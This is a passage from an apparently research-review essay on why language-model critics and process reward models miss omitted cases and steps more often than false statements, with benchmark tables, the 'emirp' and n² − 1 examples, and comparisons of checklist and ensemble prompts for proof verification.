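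Two controls are missing, as Madiraju also points out. One is a set of solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which would show whether the smaller judges reject anything. The other is an instruction to check that every step is present. The largest judge also ran in a compressed 4-bit version on different software from the others, so its ability to detect invented facts may not come from size alone.

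The same paper reports the opposite pattern when models had to solve problems instead of judging solutions: they detected missing facts more often than invented ones. Gemma-4-E2B marked 86.7% of questions as unanswerable when they asked for a fact that the problem didn't give, but only 48.7% when they asserted a made-up value for that fact. Accepting the supplied value isn't clearly an error either, since it can be a sensible reading of the question. Still, the result suggests that whether a model detects an omission depends on what it has to do with the missing item.

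### Missing conditions and a missing case

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a process reward model to write an analysis of each step before scoring it, and tests the model on PRMBench, a benchmark that scores different kinds of error separately. The benchmark's "prerequisite sensitivity" category measures whether a critic notices that the reasoning lacks a necessary condition. Such an error is more like dividing without checking that the divisor is nonzero than like missing a case or skipping a line.

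The next table compares it with the average of four "soundness" categories, which include steps that contradict known facts or each other, and with the category for unnecessary steps. Higher scores are better.

| Critic | Missing conditions | Soundness, average | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 70.9 | 57.0 |
| o1-mini | 61.8 | 72.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6 | 71.0 | 49.0 |
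| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 61.2 | 71.2 | 52.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.2 | 45.7 | 44.0 |

The first four critics scored 8 to 13 points lower on missing conditions than on soundness. Math-Shepherd, a much weaker PRM, scored about the same on both. The gap may only be visible in critics that are reasonably good at finding false statements, as with the largest judge in Madiraju's experiment. Most of these critics did even worse on unnecessary steps than on missing conditions, a pattern that also appeared in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*.

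She and colleagues also give an example of a true missing case. The problem defines an emirp as an integer that becomes a prime when its digits are reversed, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The natural method is to test the primes in order:

| Prime | Reversed | Is the reversed number prime? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | Yes |
| 13 | 31 | Yes |
| 17 | 71 | Yes |
| 19 | 91 | No, 91 = 7 × 13 |
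| 23 | 32 | No |

The answer is 19. Step 7 of the model-written solution identifies 19 as prime but never reverses it. Step 8 reverses 23, correctly finds that 32 is not prime, and gives 23 as the answer. Like the proof about n² − 1, the solution is correct on the cases it tests but skips the one that makes its conclusion false.

Two PRMs scored step 8 at 0.99 and 0.86, where 1 means certainly correct. R-PRM scored it at 0.05, and its analysis contained the objection that the solution had not properly checked whether a smaller prime also fails.

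This example is limited evidence because She and colleagues chose it to show what their model could do. Their other example is an error of commission, in which a solution takes the cube root of (12t)² and gets 12t^(2/3) instead of 12^(2/3)t^(2/3). The same two PRMs scored that step 0.94 and 0.87, about as high as they scored the solution that skipped a case. The two examples therefore give no reason to think that omissions were harder for these PRMs to detect.

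### Flawed proofs

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison on proofs. Yang and colleagues trained critics to accept or reject whole proofs of competition problems. Two people labelled each of the 238 proofs in the test set. Yang and colleagues then sorted the 97 flawed proofs by hand into three kinds and compared an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training.

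| Kind of error | Flawed proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing unjustified assumptions | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic flow | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Making up non-existent conclusions | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% |

If "incomplete logic flow" stands for omissions and "making up non-existent conclusions" for false statements, the critic caught both about equally often, with a rate for omissions a little over one percentage point higher. But with only 55 and 27 proofs, the true difference could easily be 10 or 15 points in either direction.

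Training helped with both kinds of error, apparently without making the critic reject more sound proofs. Overall accuracy was 71.6% before training and 76.8% after, which implies that the critic accepted about 90% of the sound proofs both times.

It is less clear that the categories separate omissions from other errors. Yang and colleagues illustrate faulty logic flow with an attempted proof that the second player can force a win in a game. Two players take turns writing S or O in a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to complete "SOS" wins. The proof relies on a trap made of two S's with two empty squares between them. A player who writes in either empty square lets the opponent complete "SOS". The proof asserts that the second player can always set such a trap because there are 2,000 squares, but it doesn't explain how to do so against an opponent trying to prevent it.

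This example omits something essential, but it also contains an unsupported sentence that the critic can question. The proof about n² − 1 has no such sentence before its conclusion. The category therefore seems to include both missing arguments and unjustified claims, and it is impossible to tell how many of the 55 proofs lack a case.

In this example, the critic accepted the proof before training and rejected it afterwards. One correct reason it gave was that the first player might prevent the trap, but another was that the proof left the word "trap" undefined, although the proof defines it. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures depend only on the final verdict, so rejecting a flawed proof counts as fully correct even if the critic never mentions the actual fault. Accuracy would probably be lower if the reasons counted too, as it was in *AdvancedMathBench*, but these figures can't show whether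 it would fall further for omissions than for false statements.

Some of the flawed proofs that Yang and colleagues generated contain clear omissions. One problem is to find all polynomials that turn every number written only with 1s into another such number. The proof gives a family of polynomials that work, but its claim that there are no others is unsupported. Another proof is meant to cover every convex polygon, but it treats only a quadrilateral and doesn't explain why that is enough. The reduction is valid in that problem, but it needs an argument, just as an unsupported "without loss of generality" would. Yang and colleagues don't report separate detection rates for proofs like these, which would be more informative than the three broad categories.

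### Do people have the same weakness?

The people in Park and colleagues' study clearly missed omissions more often than other errors. They found fewer than two in five omissions and about two in three of the other errors. Their answers also depended on the verdict at the end of the reasoning. The next table separates chains by whether their verdict matched the label in the original dataset.

| Chain | Reported an error, verdict matched | Reported an error, verdict didn't match |
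|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

People reported omissions more often when the verdict was wrong, but this probably reflects disagreement with the verdict rather than closer reading, because reports of omissions rose by 17 points while false alarms rose by 23. If readers of mathematics behave the same way, a proof of a true claim, like the twin about n³ − n, would get less scrutiny than it needs. People reported errors less often when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely", and the effect was largest for omissions.

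These were crowd workers reading about unfamiliar scenarios, and most of them had no reason to study the text closely. Evidence from professionals is less consistent. Fox and colleagues cite Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap is specific to machine judges, although they call the comparison only indicative because the task and material differed from theirs.

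*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, concludes instead from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify. The two conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because how hard an error is to find depends on how the researchers planted it, and a subtle factual error can be as easy to overlook as an omission. The physicians missed at least two-thirds of both kinds of error, so they aren't a reliable safeguard against omissions.

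In mathematics, Nie and colleagues' corrections to Hard2Verify show that expert annotators overlooked both false steps and an omission. This is only a small clue, because the corrections cover five solutions, too few to estimate a rate, and nobody has reported how many omissions the annotators had a chance to miss.

A proper comparison with mathematicians would also have to account for the gaps they accept on purpose. Andersen's interviews suggest that a referee who says nothing about a missing argument may have noticed the gap and judged it acceptable. A study that counts reported errors, as Park and colleagues did, would record that referee as having missed the omission. To avoid this, the study would have to ask referees directly whether the proof covers every case.

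### Missing cases and current models

The skipped test of 19 is the only planted or natural error in these studies that is clearly a missing case in mathematics. This example and the Hard2Verify critic that passed a proof covering only odd values of m show that critics sometimes overlook missing cases, but two examples can't show how often. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Madiraju concern deleted lines, PRMBench concerns missing conditions, and Yang and colleagues' category probably includes some missing cases among other gaps.

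I would therefore not rely much on the large gaps found in moral reasoning and clinical notes to predict how a critic handles a proof by cases.

 

None of the mathematical comparisons includes a leading model from late 2026. Li and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and the PRMBench scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. The breakdown in *ProofVerifier* covers one 8-billion-parameter model before and after training, and Madiraju's largest judge has 26 billion parameters. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models on Hard2Verify but didn't separate the results by type of error.

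## Why is an absence harder to notice than a false statement?

A critic can reject the line 7 × 8 = 54 by redoing the multiplication. To find the fault in the proof about n² − 1, it has to think of a kind of integer that the proof never treats. Some evidence supports each of three explanations of why this might be harder. The critic may have no way to know whether a list of cases is complete. A language model's attention mechanism may work poorly when there is no text to attend to. Or the critic may silently fill the gap in the reasoning and then accept the solution. More than one of these could be true, and the evidence for all three comes from answer keys, poems and logic puzzles rather than from proofs by cases.

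### Missing information

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models write the answer keys and test suites that other systems use to decide what counts as correct. If S* is the set of acceptable answers and Ŝ is the list the model writes, a wrong inclusion is in Ŝ but not in S*, and an omission is in S* but not in Ŝ.

Suppose a reviewer can name any candidate and learn, with perfect reliability, whether it belongs to S*. The reviewer has fewer questions than there are candidates outside Ŝ, and doesn't know how many members S* has or any other fact that would show the list to be complete. Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove what they call Observation 2:

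- Any wrong inclusion takes only one question to expose, because it is already on the list.
- The reviewer can never certify that the list omits nothing, because at least one candidate outside the list goes untested.

Suppose the candidates are the numbers 1 to 6, the list under review is Ŝ = {2, 4}, and the reviewer can ask whether each of three numbers belongs to the correct set, S*. The reviewer learns that 2 belongs and 4 does not, so the list wrongly includes 4. The reviewer then asks about 1, which does not belong either. These answers fit both S* = {2} and S* = {2, 5}, so the reviewer can't tell whether the list omits 5. Asking about 5 instead of 1 would have left 1, 3 and 6 untested. The general proof works the same way. If the reviewer never asks about a candidate w, the answers are the same whether or not S* contains w.

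In the proof about n² − 1, Ŝ is the set of remainders that the proof treats, {1, 2}, and S* is the set it has to treat, {0, 1, 2}. A critic that examines only the cases on the page finds that the proof needs both, and it would find the same if S* were {1, 2}. To find the omission, it has to think of remainder 0 itself.

Observation 2 doesn't explain much here. Division by 3 leaves only three possible remainders, so the critic has only one more case to check. Any model that can write steps 2 and 3 can presumably list all three. Observation 2 better fits the false claim that x² ≥ x for every real number, provided that the critic tests one number at a time. There are infinitely many numbers to try, and every integer satisfies the inequality. But a critic that compares the intervals in the proof with the whole real line will find the gap at once. That comparison is a coverage argument, which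 Observation 2 assumes the reviewer lacks.

The critic also has to check whether the proof covers every case, as well as whether the claim is true. In the twin, the claim about n³ − n holds for every integer, so a search for counterexamples will never find one, even if the proof doesn't treat n = 3k.

Chen and colleagues prove only that a reviewer without a coverage argument can't certify that nothing is missing. Such a reviewer may still notice an omission. The result applies to people as well as machines, so it doesn't predict that models will be worse than people at catching omissions. The physicians whom Fox and colleagues cite faced the same limit and caught omissions about as often as other errors.

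### Planted errors in answer keys

Chen and colleagues also tested how well models find errors in answer keys. In one experiment, each of 114 items had a list of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word that fit the rule. GPT-5.1 reviewed each key in three versions: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words deleted. It could propose words to remove and words to add.

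| Planted error | Detection rate | Same kind of edit proposed for an intact key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words added | 94.3% | 64.0% | 30 points |
| Correct words deleted | 63.6% | 54.4% | 9 points |

The raw rate for omissions looks better than it should because the model often proposed additions to keys that needed none. After those false alarms are subtracted, the 95% interval for omissions is about −1 to 20 points, so the model may have found deleted words only because it tends to add words. The interval for wrong inclusions is 22 to 40 points.

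Observation 2 can't explain this result, because GPT-5.1 could see all 15 words and could have tested every one that was not in the key. Part of the reason may be that models are worse at listing the members of a set than at judging candidates one by one. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 93% when it judged each word separately and 67% when it had to list all the words that satisfied the rule. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of reported items that are right and the share of right items that are reported.) With reasoning turned on, it scored 98% on both tasks. A scratchpad presumably lets the model go through the words one at a time. If GPT-5.1 reviewed the keys with reasoning off, as in most of these experiments, it had little room to do that.

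Reasoning helped less reliably when no short rule determined the right answers. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for programs, then compared the suites' verdicts with the models' own judgements of the same programs. Reasoning cut the gap from 27 points to 10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't help GPT-5.1. The proof about n² − 1 is more like the word lists, since a short rule generates the remainders. A combinatorial proof whose cases follow no obvious pattern may be more like the test suites.

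An earlier version of the experiment used lists of synonyms and showed the reviewers only the key, which is closer to the situation in Observation 2. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong inclusions but only 10% and 15% of the omissions. The larger Qwen2.5-72B found 38% of the omissions, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unneeded additions to each intact key, though some of those may have been good synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked. Even so, a critic that reports many omissions isn't necessarily good at finding them.

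If reviewers mostly catch wrong inclusions, each round of review removes bad entries but leaves the omissions, which become a growing share of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues report a pattern like this in a system that produces school exam questions, where errors in the answer keys included 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. They treat this only as a hint, because the grader that sorted the errors confirmed just a quarter of its failing verdicts on such questions when it ran again. Similarly, a writer who corrects whatever a step-by-step critic marks as false may end up with a proof in which every line before the conclusion is true but a case is still missing.

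### Attention with nothing to attend to

The explanation based on attention comes from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. A simple program could do this perfectly, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71.2%.

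Three of the models also did the reverse task, for which Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests. On deletions, they scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on pull requests. The comparison is biased towards insertions, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or in code even to someone who never looks at the original. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

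Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To process a token (a word or part of a word), the model compares a query vector q with a key vector k_j for each token j that it can see. It then takes an average of those tokens' contents, in which token j has the weight

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. Every token in the text has a key, but a deleted line has none in the copy. The weights also add up to 1 for any query, so a search for a line that isn't there still returns a mixture of lines that are. In the proof about n² − 1, the model can attend to the lines about 3k + 1 and 3k + 2, but there is no line about 3k.

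To test the idea, Fu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever they had deleted a line. In one version it was a row of underscores, and in the other it was the phrase "missing line" in angle brackets. The table gives the average F1, in percent, over the three kinds of document.

| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
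| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The better placeholder raised scores by 16 to 22 points. Fu and colleagues describe this as a 41.9% improvement, which is relative to the scores without placeholders.

I think this is weak support for the attention explanation. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also reveals how many lines are missing and where. The model then only has to copy out the lines in the same places in the original, which people would find easier too. A cleaner test would put the same neutral mark between all the lines of the copy, so that the model could attend to every possible gap without being shown which ones were real.

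The placeholders also left much of the problem unsolved. With them, GPT-4.1-mini's score on poems rose from 30% to 50%, still only about half its score on insertions.

The explanation also doesn't account for the differences between documents. Neither a deleted number nor a deleted line of code has a key in the copy, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% on number sequences and 36% on pull requests. Many of the sequences rise or fall by a fixed step, so a reader who sees 117, 125, 129 can tell that 121 is missing. An absence may be much easier to find when a rule determines what should be there, which would fit Chen and colleagues' results on reasoning and word lists.

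Models scored lower when fewer lines were missing, but this may be partly due to how F1 is calculated. A model that finds all 10 missing lines and wrongly reports 2 others has an F1 of 91%. If only 1 line is missing, and the model finds it but also wrongly reports 2 others, its F1 is 50%. So the result may be less discouraging than it looks for proofs, which might lack only a single case.

Like the test on clinical notes, the benchmark gives the model a complete source to compare with, which a critic reading a proof doesn't have. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that deleted lines are a simpler kind of absence than omitted reasoning, and that they didn't calculate error bars.

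It is unclear how current models would do. The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers only the original 14 models, and its top score is still 71.2%. Reasoning helped those models somewhat, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9% to 69.6%. Fox and colleagues saw a larger effect in their clinical notes. With a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript before checking the note, letting the judge reason raised its score on omissions from 55% to 67% (guessing would give 50%). Reasoning doesn't change how attention works, so attention can't be setting a fixed limit on these scores.

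### Gap filling

A critic could also understand perfectly well what an argument needs and fail to object because it has supplied the missing part itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give an example from a set of logic puzzles, in which models derive a conclusion from numbered rules and facts. Rule 5 of one puzzle has the form

Operational ∧ Dispensers → Controlled,

where ∧ means "and". The model QwQ-32B had already established "Operational", and the puzzle gave "Dispensers" as a fact. The model concluded "Controlled" from these two statements without citing Rule 5.

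Wu and colleagues translated the step into formal logic and checked it with Prover9, an automated theorem prover. Prover9 rejected the step because the two cited statements can both be true while "Controlled" is false, but the language-model judges accepted it. When another model's solution cited Rule 5 for the same conclusion, Prover9 and the judges all accepted the step. Wu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to reconstruct missing rules and give the solution credit for them.

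But the judges had a reasonable excuse. Rule 5 was one of the puzzle's premises, so the conclusion follows from what the solver knew, and only the citation is missing. Many teachers would consider this omission harmless, but not the omission of the case n = 3k.

This is also a single example, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often it happens. They describe the opposite error too, in which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step that combined several inferences. The step concluded "not C" from "A or B", "if A then not C" and "if B then not C", and Prover9 confirmed the inference. In a broader comparison, language-model judges agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps, while the best version of the method with Prover9 agreed on 98.8%. These figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so they don't show that judges are too generous overall.

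A reader can't tell from a verdict of "valid" whether the judge filled the gap or never saw it. The proof about n² − 1 and its twin could help distinguish the two. A critic that works out the case n = 3k would accept the twin, where the case holds, and reject the original, where it fails. A critic that overlooks the case, or assumes it holds, would accept both. Researchers would still have to read the critic's explanations, since a critic might reject the original only because it tried n = 3 and got 8.

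A critic might also notice the omission and not report it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a similar failure in question answering, where models may recognize that a question lacks essential information and still give a definite answer. A critic could likewise note in its reasoning that the case n = 3k is missing, decide that it is easy, and report no error.

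Gap filling fits Madiraju's experiment with deleted lines of arithmetic, but it can't explain the results on answer keys or poems. Chen and colleagues invited their reviewers to add missing words, and Fu and colleagues asked only for the missing lines, so the model had no reason in either case to excuse a gap it had found and leave it unreported.

### The remedy each explanation predicts

If the problem is missing information, the remedy is a coverage argument, in which the critic states why the proof's cases are exhaustive before accepting it. For the proof about n² − 1, the critic would naturally state that every integer has the form 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and comparing this list with the proof would reveal the missing case. Telling the critic to read more carefully wouldn't be enough, because it adds nothing to what the critic knows about the possible cases.

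Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests asking for the rule that generates the cases rather than for a list of them. Qwen2.5-3B had an F1 of 26% when it listed the words that satisfied a rule, but when it wrote a short program to test each word, the program's selections scored 99.9%. The prompt stated the rule, though, whereas a critic may have to work out which cases a proof should cover.

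The attention explanation predicts that critics will do better with something concrete to look at, such as an outline of the proof with a heading for each remainder, including an empty one for n = 3k. But as Fox and colleagues point out, an evaluator who knows where to put a placeholder has already found the omission. The critic would therefore need a list of required cases from a source other than the proof, much as Fox and colleagues' more successful judges listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one. If such a list helped, it would be hard to tell why, because it provides both a coverage argument and text to attend to.

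To counter gap filling, critics could be told not to repair the argument silently, and to report anything the proof needs and doesn't contain, even if it is easy to supply. This instruction doesn't name any cases or mark any gaps, so if it worked by itself, that would be good evidence that critics had been filling gaps. It would probably also cause more false rejections, since a critic that took it literally would object to the skipped expansion of (3k + 1)².

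## Do checklists and targeted prompts help?

Telling a critic which kinds of omission to look for can greatly raise its detection rate. But some prompts do this mostly by making the critic reject more arguments overall, including sound ones. No experiment on such prompts has reported separate results for missing cases in proofs.

### Better detection or more rejection

Park and colleagues found that judges often overlook deleted sentences in moral reasoning, and they also tried three prompts. In the generic prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In the second, they defined omission, contradiction and hallucination and asked which of these, if any, was present. In the third, they also told the judge to check whether a premise that the verdict needed was missing.

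| Prompt | Intact chains rejected | Omissions detected | Contradictions detected | Hallucinations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

With the list of error types, the judge got better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Its detection rate for omissions rose 48 points over the generic prompt, with no increase in false alarms. The omission-targeted prompt raised the rate another 11 points, but the judge then rejected half of the intact chains.

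A simple calculation shows how little those 11 points are worth. Suppose a critic rejects a share h of flawed arguments and a share f of sound ones. Now make it also reject, at random, a share r of everything it would have accepted. The two rates become

h′ = h + r(1 − h) and f′ = f + r(1 − f).

The detection rate rises even though the extra rejections don't depend on the arguments. The difference between the two rates shrinks because h′ − f′ = (1 − r)(h − f).

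With the list of error types, the detection rate h for omissions is 0.79 and the false-alarm rate f is 0.20. Randomly rejecting a fraction r = 0.375 of what the judge accepts would raise f to 0.50 and h to 0.87. The omission-targeted prompt reached h = 0.90, so random rejection would have produced most of its extra detections. On contradictions and hallucinations, the omission-targeted prompt did worse than random rejection, which can never lower a detection rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the judge applied the category named in the prompt too widely.

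The result for the list may be somewhat inflated, because Park and colleagues had screened the altered chains with a judge that used the same error types. They also point out that to write a targeted prompt, someone must already suspect the kind of error the critic is missing. Naming the problem doesn't always help either. Fox and colleagues found that judges told to check clinical notes for completeness still detected omissions at close to chance.

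Strict prompts can have the same drawback in mathematics. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared three existing grading prompts on Olympiad-level proofs. The prompt that enforces strict step-by-step evaluation brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also led them to reject many sound proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound and on flawed proofs) fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent local problem.

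### A search for better prompts

Naik and colleagues mainly wanted to know why small open-weight models check proofs less accurately than leading ones. On average, the small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher, while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The researchers read the critics' explanations for accepting flawed proofs and found that critics often either repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it or made up an argument for the missing part. The second pattern is gap filling, this time in actual proofs. They say that both patterns are prevalent in all the models, but they give no counts.

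They then searched for prompts that would prevent these failures, using 140 flawed proofs and 60 sound ones. GPT-5 Mini first described the error in each flawed proof, using a correct proof and a grading rubric. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote and revised prompts for the critic, gpt-oss-120b. The goal was for at least one prompt to lead the critic to the right error in each flawed proof. A prompt succeeded on a flawed proof only if the critic rejected the proof and its complaint matched GPT-5 Mini's description, as judged by another call to gpt-oss-120b.

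The search produced twelve prompts, which together caught all but 3 of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction says 5). The strictest single prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", caught 108. Several of the twelve name omissions explicitly:

| What the critic should check | Prompts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Missing cases | Competition Coordinator, Proof Repair |
| Edge cases and boundary conditions | Extreme Skeptic |
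| "Without loss of generality" claims that leave out essential cases | Logic Chain Verifier |
| Division or other algebra done without checking its conditions | Non-Sequitur Detector, Justification Gap Finder |
| Theorems applied without checking their conditions | Unverified Claim Hunter, Competition Coordinator, Extreme Skeptic |

None of the twelve includes an explicit instruction for the critic to check that a list of solutions is complete. Naik and colleagues don't report how many of the 140 errors were omissions, so it is unclear whether the prompts in the table caught the kinds of error they name.

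The total of 137 overstates what a working critic could achieve. An error counts as found if any one of twelve attempts finds it, and Claude Code had revised the prompts using those same proofs. GPT-5 Mini's descriptions could also be wrong, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them.

The prompts also reject many sound proofs. On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, the false rejection rate for a single prompt was as high as 37.3%. A critic that rejected a proof whenever any prompt did would have a false rejection rate at least that high. If twelve prompts each wrongly rejected 15% of sound proofs independently, the combination would reject 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86%. Real prompts tend to reject the same proofs, so the actual figure would be lower.

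### Asking the critic to repair the proof

The most unusual of the twelve prompts, Proof Repair, tells the critic to try to fix the proof and to reject it if it can name specific changes the proof needs. Another prompt, Strict Grader, forbids the critic to fill gaps, whereas Proof Repair uses the critic's tendency to fill them by treating the repair as evidence against the proof.

In one example from Naik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b accepted a proof under an ordinary grading prompt after inventing a central justification that the proof lacked. With Proof Repair, the same model reported that the case analysis was incomplete. The gap-filling explanation predicts this result, but Proof Repair also lists "a missing case" among the signs of an incorrect proof, so either the repair or the hint could have caused the change. Running the prompt without that list would help to separate the two effects.

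In the running example, a critic following this prompt would try to add the case n = 3k, get 9k² − 1, and find that no repair can make the claim true. In the twin, the repair works and takes one line. Naik and colleagues describe the prompt as rejecting a proof only if the necessary fixes are nontrivial, which might let the twin pass. But under the published wording, any concrete change the proof needs is enough to reject it, so the twin fails.

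*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a prompt that does make this exception. It separates a genuine gap, which a small amount of local work can't repair, from an acceptable elision, where the unjustified step is correct and either obvious to an expert or in no need of explicit justification. The twin would probably count as an elision, but the running example can't, because its conclusion is false. To tell them apart, the critic has to work out the case n = 3k, which a careless critic skips. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) instead deducts points for a missed edge case that is easy to settle, usually only one or two.

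### Combining the prompts

Because the twelve prompts were too strict to use alone, Naik and colleagues ran a second search, this time for the highest balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble uses eight prompts, not including Proof Repair. It runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

The ensemble raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points over each model's best ordinary prompt, and the models gave the same verdict more consistently when asked again. On the set of 1,000 proofs, gpt-oss-120b's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 14% with the ensemble. Both kinds of error fell, so the gain can't come from the models just rejecting more proofs.

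Nine of the twelve calls use prompts that mention missing cases. Five of these use the general prompt, and four use specialized prompts. A proof fails only if at least five calls reject it, so if only those four specialized calls reject a proof for a missing case, it still passes with exactly the eight votes it needs.

Naik and colleagues also merged all twelve prompts into one and asked once, which worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times didn't match the ensemble either. The benefit seems to come from separate calls that look for different things, so adding a long checklist to a single prompt is unlikely to fix a critic.

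This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' result, where adding three definitions to one prompt helped a lot. This may be because their generic prompt required very little, whereas the ordinary prompts for proofs already required a detailed analysis. Their list was also much shorter. Nobody has tested how long a checklist can get before it stops helping.

### A list of error types at every step

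Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, applied a short list to every step separately. Their method, ParaStepVerifier, splits a solution into steps and gives each one its own call. The critic sees the problem and the whole solution but has to judge whether the current step follows from the problem and the steps before it. It then checks the step for five types of error:

- guessing from specific examples instead of giving a general argument;
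- unsystematic trial and error;
- circular reasoning;
- mistakes in handling inequalities;
- logical fallacies.

The list does not include missing cases, but its first item, guessing from examples, is similar. In one of their examples, the task is to find all non-negative integers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The model-written solution tries a handful of values of n and concludes that (0, 0) is the only answer. The answer is correct, but the solution never rules out larger values of n. The first item gives a critic a reason to reject the concluding step.

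Guo, Yang and colleagues tested the list and the step-by-step procedure separately on model-written solutions to 204 competition problems. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting flawed solutions.

| Critic | Whole solution | Whole solution, with list | Each step | Each step, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
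| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

The list raised the score in every comparison. For three of the four models, adding the list to a whole-solution prompt helped more than checking each step without it.

But this kind of F1 can rise even when the critic gets no better at separating flawed solutions from sound ones. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are flawed and a critic rejects 40 of the 100 at random, 24 flawed and 16 sound. Its F1 is 48%. If it rejects all 100, its F1 is 75%.

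The proportions in the actual data are similar. Of the 204 problems, 146 have a checkable answer, and experts found unsound reasoning in 60.3% of the solutions to these. Rejecting all of those solutions would give an F1 of about 75%, more than QwQ-32B and o1-mini scored with the full method. The comparison is only approximate, because the other 58 problems ask for proofs and their share of flawed solutions may differ. But an increase from 53% to 74% could come largely from rejecting more solutions, whether sound or flawed. The scores above 80% are better evidence that the critics could tell flawed solutions from sound ones. Comparing false rejection rates with and without the list would show how much of the improvement is real.

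### Asking only about completeness

Another way to focus a critic is to tell it to look only for omissions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* does this in a filter for model-written solutions to problems with known answers. One call to gpt-oss-120b compares the final answer with the correct one. A second call judges only whether the solution explains enough steps, with instructions not to verify overall correctness. As before, the prompt allows missed edge cases that are easy to settle.

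The researchers compared the filter with GPT-5.4's judgements of full correctness on 200 solutions:

| Check | Agreement with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 73.0% |
| Completeness only | 88.0% |
| Both | 91.5% |

The completeness check agreed with GPT-5.4 more often than the answer check did, even though its instructions excluded judging correctness. The researchers examined the 17 disagreements by hand and sided with the completeness check in 4 and with GPT-5.4 in 13. In 10 of those 13, the completeness check had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. Most of those 10 solutions used a technique that could plausibly have led to a correct proof.

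Even a critic whose only job was to find omissions erred mainly by accepting them. The 10 misses don't give a detection rate because the number of incomplete solutions in the sample is unknown. The researchers also looked only at disagreements between the two models, so they would not have seen any omission that both overlooked.

### A checklist for the five kinds of omission

The following checklist is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Like the list of seven possible issues that o4-mini used to annotate part of the Open Proof Corpus, it names the kinds of problem to look for. The critic asks these questions at each step, with the problem and the earlier steps in view:

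1. **Cases.** Does the step draw a conclusion from separate cases? If so, do they cover everything in the claim?
2. **Boundaries.** Does the step name a maximum or minimum, or make a claim about an interval? If so, has the argument dealt with the endpoints?
3. **Division.** Does the step divide by something or cancel a factor? If so, has the argument shown that it isn't zero?
4. **Without loss of generality.** Does the step restrict attention to convenient objects? If so, can a transformation that preserves the claim reach them from every other object?
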